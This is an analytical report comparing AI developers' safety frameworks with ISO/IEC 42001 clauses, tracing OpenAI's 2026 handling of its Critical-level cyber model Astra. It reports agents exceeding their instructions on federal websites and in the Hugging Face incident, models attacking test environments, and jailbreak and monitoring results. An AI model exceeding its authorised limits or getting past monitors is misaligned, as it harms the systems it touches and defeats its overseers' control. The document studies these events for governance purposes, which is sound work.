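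Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all hold or report ISO/IEC 42001 certification for some of their work, yet none of their frameworks scored above 34%. Both can be true because a company can reliably follow its own rules even if they omit much of what an aviation regulator would expect. For instance, every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, although clause 6.1.1 requires a certified company to have some kind of risk criteria. A company may have recorded these in an internal document that the researchers did not count.

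The same explanation may apply to internal audit, on which seven of the twelve companies scored zero. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits, so a certified company must carry them out for the work the certificate covers. If the company extended the certificate to cover its framework and mentioned the audits there, it could improve its score with little new work. The companies also have the most to learn from each other in governance, where a framework that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75%.

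The scores have several limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They measure whether a promise exists, not whether a threshold is too high or an auditor too weak. A company that breaks its promises can also outscore one that does more than it publishes. The researchers note that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on the model, despite a commitment in its framework to share test results. Scoring also involves judgement, although two researchers made the first assessments and two others reviewed all of them. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

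Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, not the 2026 rewrite. The rewrite might gain points for its Risk Reports and lose some for dropping the pause commitment, but only a new assessment could determine the net effect on the score.

### Standards in California's SB 53

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, their approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, but the law does not name it or require a certificate. A developer could explain how it uses ISO/IEC 42001, or rely on other standards.

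Anthropic does not mention ISO/IEC 42001 in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but any account of its standards for SB 53 belongs in its separate compliance documents. Stelling and colleagues report that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which they found less comprehensive than the Responsible Scaling Policy then in force. A company that wanted a single management system would have to include both its legal documents and its voluntary framework in the scope, and make sure they all used the same thresholds and procedures.

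A developer can show that it complies with the EU AI Act's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets the code's risk management criteria. This gives a public authority a reason to examine the framework's content, which a certification auditor would largely leave to the company.

A certificate would not settle whether a company had obeyed either law. EY CertifyPoint's energy management certificate for Google, for example, states that it grants no immunity from legal obligations. The records behind a certificate could still matter, because SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation, but if an auditor recorded that a company had skipped a test its framework required, that record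 might help the state prove its case. The company would then have a reason to fix the problem quickly, but also to keep its published promises vague.

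## What happens when a real threshold crossing is taken through the clauses?

Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced many of its decisions about Astra within days of making them, so outsiders can compare them with ISO/IEC 42001 clause by clause. The comparison assumes that OpenAI's AI management system covered Astra during development. OpenAI's public description of its certificate does not make clear whether it did, but the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the May 2026 document on its legal duties in California and the European Union, lists ISO 42001 among the standards that inform how it reduces frontier risks.

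### From the first warning to the release

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which did not involve Astra. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. On August 18, it explained the slowdown and promised to revise its Preparedness Framework. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical level and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. The model had launched by September 11, when Siddiqui (2026) described heavy demand for it in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

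More pauses followed the launch. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. A few days later, the company delayed a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

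| When | What OpenAI held back | Reason it gave | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| From July, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring |
| From August 7 | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | It could not rule out the Critical level | Each activity meets the controls |
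| Until August 28 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | It wanted more evidence of alignment and a more secure training environment | New safety and security requirements are in place |
| From late September | Training of its latest models | Agents had exceeded their instructions | OpenAI is "confident that we have additional safeguards" |
| From September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" | Presumably, meeting that bar |

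Only the August 7 pause clearly follows from the rule for Critical models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The other pauses came from incidents or from standards that OpenAI was still raising.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* includes a section on resuming frontier training with stronger defences, so the company had turned to restarting work by October 23. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's November 30 post *People must remain in control of the future*, the company described its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models as damaging to its competitive position. It therefore proposed shared thresholds at which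 every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. It did not specify where the first threshold would be.

### The criterion

Under clause 6.1.1, OpenAI would have needed written risk criteria before Astra's test results arrived. It had published a definition of the Critical level and a release rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An auditor would ask what counts as severe, and OpenAI has two answers. The *Preparedness Framework* refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

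A cyberattack that cost $20 billion and killed nobody would therefore count under the second document but not the first. When OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, it referred only to the Preparedness Framework. It may have judged the smaller harms separately, because the second document also governs releases. An ISO/IEC 42001 system could contain both criteria, but its records would have to show which one each decision used.

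Outsiders also can't see what OpenAI counts as sufficient. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to acceptable levels of risk and appropriate safety margins without defining either.

### The assessment

The August warning is a good example of a significant change under clause 8.2. The clause would have required OpenAI to reassess the risk and keep the results, and OpenAI did publish a good deal of evidence.

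Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. These two results support the conclusion much more strongly than the perfect score alone, and an auditor could cite them as evidence that the risk assessment process gives valid results, as clause 6.1.2 requires.

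These results show what Astra can do, but they do not determine the level of risk, which clause 6.1.2 requires. OpenAI's announcement gives no estimate of how often attackers would get past the safeguards or how much damage they would cause. The company may have one, because the *Frontier Governance Framework* states that OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks.

The date of the warning also needs to be recorded. The announcement of August 7 dates OpenAI's conclusion to the previous night, but the post of August 18 dates it to August 7. The difference matters because the conclusion also triggered a new rule requiring OpenAI to monitor all use of Astra with tools. An auditor would need the exact time to check whether anyone ran the model unmonitored after the rule took effect.

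Clause 8.4 would also have required an impact assessment, and the safeguards themselves have effects to consider. OpenAI warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review a flagged action, while a task running through the API stops. A business that leaves an agent repairing its billing software overnight could find the job unfinished in the morning.

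### The treatment plan

OpenAI identified two ways Astra could lead to severe harm. An attacker could misuse it, or it could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. Clause 6.1.3 would have required a treatment plan for both risks, with the controls listed in the statement of applicability.

To guard against misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers, and set stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. It also restricted the model's most advanced security abilities to a small group of testers, and plans to widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work. To guard against unauthorised actions, it relied on alignment training and monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop a task. During development, it added isolated test environments, limited network access and strengthened protection for the model weights.

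Clause 8.3 requires the developer to verify that such measures work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by about four-fifths. But attackers can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the classifiers and account checks should catch some of them, so this calculation is more useful for showing why several layers help than for estimating the actual risk.

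OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The strength of Astra's result depends on how many tests OpenAI ran. For example, if there were 100 tests, a model that misbehaves 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing them all.

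The most useful record for an auditor would be the target OpenAI set before it ran these tests. If the target was a refusal rate of 90%, Astra passed with 91.5%. If the target was 95%, or OpenAI set no figure, the result is an improvement on the last model but doesn't show that the treatment achieved what the company had planned.

### Approval of the residual risk

Clause 6.1.3 would have required a manager's approval, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already gives such decisions to the company's leadership. The September announcement states only what "we believe", so readers don't learn who approved the release, when, or whether the Safety Advisory Group agreed.

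Decisions about development needed approval as well as release, because a Critical model needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI continued some smaller-scale work on Astra in August, and on August 28 it restarted the large training run for future versions of the model. It confirmed the Critical level four days later.

That order leaves it unclear which rule applied to the restart, because OpenAI could have treated Astra as Critical from the first warning or waited for confirmation. The evidence favours the first reading. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule that out, and by August 18 OpenAI required its strictest security for work on Astra. A signed approval for the restart would show which rule OpenAI applied.

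The same process ended in a refusal when OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Under clause 6.1.3, a manager could have accepted that risk and released the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is stricter and rules out deployment while the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. If that rule were part of the management system, releasing the model anyway would have been a nonconformity.

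### Changing the rules during the event

By August 18, OpenAI was applying safeguards that it had not yet written into the Preparedness Framework, and said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current version.

OpenAI could do more than its written rule required without creating a nonconformity, and it would have been foolish to wait for a perfect text before tightening security. Clause 6.3 would still have required it to plan changes to its management system, and clause 7.5 would have required it to control the documents that staff were using. A dated internal instruction could satisfy both. Without one, an auditor would have no rule to check the new practice against, and staff who had adopted it informally could drop it the same way.

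The rewrite came too late for Astra, which OpenAI assessed under the existing framework. On September 28 the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, and this may be part of the same rewrite. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 18, organises the safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. It includes much of what OpenAI had promised for the revised framework.

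The *Frontier Governance Framework* has firmer rules for changing its own text. OpenAI must take material updates to a board committee and publish the changes, with reasons, within 30 days. ISO/IEC 42001 requires no such publication.

### The incident as a nonconformity

Assuming OpenAI's management system required agents under test to stay within their authorised limits, the Hugging Face incident would have called for corrective action under clause 10.2, including a search for the cause and for similar cases.

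Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's new rule of monitoring models at least as capable as Sol greatly improves coverage but only partly removes this cause. OpenAI still has to judge whether a model is as capable as Sol, and a model that it underestimates could again fall outside the rule. A fuller corrective action would be to monitor every new model until tests show that it is less capable than Sol.

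Management decisions may have been a second cause. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had warned executives months earlier, and that executives wanted the tests to go ahead quickly so the models could be released on time. If this is right, better monitoring would fix only part of the problem. OpenAI would also have had to ask why its process for reporting concerns, which control A.3.3 covers, had not led anyone to act.

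It is not entirely clear which procedures applied at the time. In May, OpenAI described an incident response plan under which its teams would determine the root cause of an incident and might hold a retrospective. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, which two of the three had worked on. They wrote the letter in October, after OpenAI had dismissed them. In that passage they were defending how one of them had dealt with outside evaluators, so the remark may refer more to the rules on outside contacts than to the response plan. The version history that clause 7.5 requires would show which procedures existed in July and which came later.

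The September disclosure about government websites concerned events from the summer, so it is relevant to the search for similar cases that clause 10.2 requires. If OpenAI found the events by going back through its logs after July, it was doing what the clause requires. If it learned of them only from others, its search had missed them. Condon reports that Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, separately described activity that OpenAI had not confirmed.

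### Management review

After that summer, a management review under clause 9.3 would have had an incident, a first Critical model, several pauses and a framework that its owners thought inadequate to consider. OpenAI's post of August 18 resembles the outcome of such a review, because it sets out what had changed, what the company had decided and what it still had to do.

However, the clause requires management reviews only at planned intervals, so it would not have brought one forward. A company that held its review every January could have gone through all of these events without holding one. OpenAI's schedule has a similar limit. OpenAI promises to assess the *Frontier Governance Framework* at least once every 12 months, although incidents and changes in capability are among the factors it considers. A developer could easily fix this by requiring a management review soon after any Critical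 finding, for example within 30 days.

OpenAI has published no minutes, and outsiders can't tell whether its leaders examined the system as a whole or took one urgent decision after another.

### A safety case before a training run

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, the kind of argument that Google DeepMind already uses for models past its critical capability levels.

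*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases in terms of a system's deployment in a given context. Before a training run, the system doesn't exist yet, so the developer has to argue that it can contain and monitor whatever the training produces. OpenAI calls safety cases a "north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, since new abilities bring new complexity.

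*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. The safety argument for a training run should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run.

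| Guideline | Nearest provision | What the provision requires |
|---|---|---|
| A safety argument before a run starts or continues | 8.1 | Criteria for the process, which the company chooses |
| A dissent report and a reply | 9.2 | Impartial audits, but of conformity and not of the argument |
| A veto for each senior reviewer | 6.1.3 | Approval by designated management, with no rule on vetoes |
| A pause of all affected runs if a new weakness undermines the argument | 8.2 | A new risk assessment if the change is significant, but no pause |
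| An automatic pause if nobody responds to a priority alert in time | 8.1 | Control of the process, by means the company chooses |
| Records of agents' activity that nobody can alter | 7.5 and A.6.2.8 | Protection of documents against improper changes, and event logs |
| Public findings after a serious incident | 7.4 | A decision on what to communicate |

Clause 8.1 is the best place to require a safety case, because a developer could use it to make a reviewed safety case a criterion for starting or resuming a training run. Starting or resuming without one would be a nonconformity, and an auditor could check for this by comparing the date of the safety case's last signature with the computing logs. The safety case therefore gets the grade "room for it". Other clauses require less. Clause 6.1.3 requires managers to approve a plan, but they could approve one with only a page of reasons. Clause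 8.2 requires a risk assessment when a company proposes a significant change, which could include a very large training run, but an assessment can list risks without arguing that the company has contained them.

The auditor would have more trouble judging the quality of the argument. A team could file a weak argument on time, and the guidelines' main protection against this is the dissent report. That report works only if its writer has enough time, access and independence to find real faults. OpenAI also wants auditors to have enough access to check the content of a safety case, which goes further than a normal certification audit.

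OpenAI restarted its large training run a month before it published these guidelines. It had put new safety and security requirements in place by then, but it is not public whether anyone had written them up as a single argument or had the power to veto the restart. According to 卜, the company was still introducing the practices internally in late September.

### What the clauses would have changed

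In the summer of 2026, ISO/IEC 42001 would have required OpenAI to reassess Astra's risks after the first warning, have a manager accept any remaining risk, look for the causes of the July incident, and plan the changes to its rules. OpenAI appears to have done most of this anyway. The standard would mainly have added evidence, such as the target for the refusal tests or the name of the person who approved the restart on August 28.

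The clauses would have required little more than a record of the largest decisions. With the right records, OpenAI could have met them while continuing the large run throughout August and releasing Astra without limiting access to its strongest abilities. The Preparedness Framework's rule for Critical models prevented this. Writing that rule into the management system would have given an auditor grounds to object if the company had ignored it.

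The standard did not require OpenAI to tell the public about Astra's Critical rating, hold an urgent management review or finish the new framework by a certain date. OpenAI chose to announce the rating, and did so within a day of its first conclusion. It set no public deadline for the framework.
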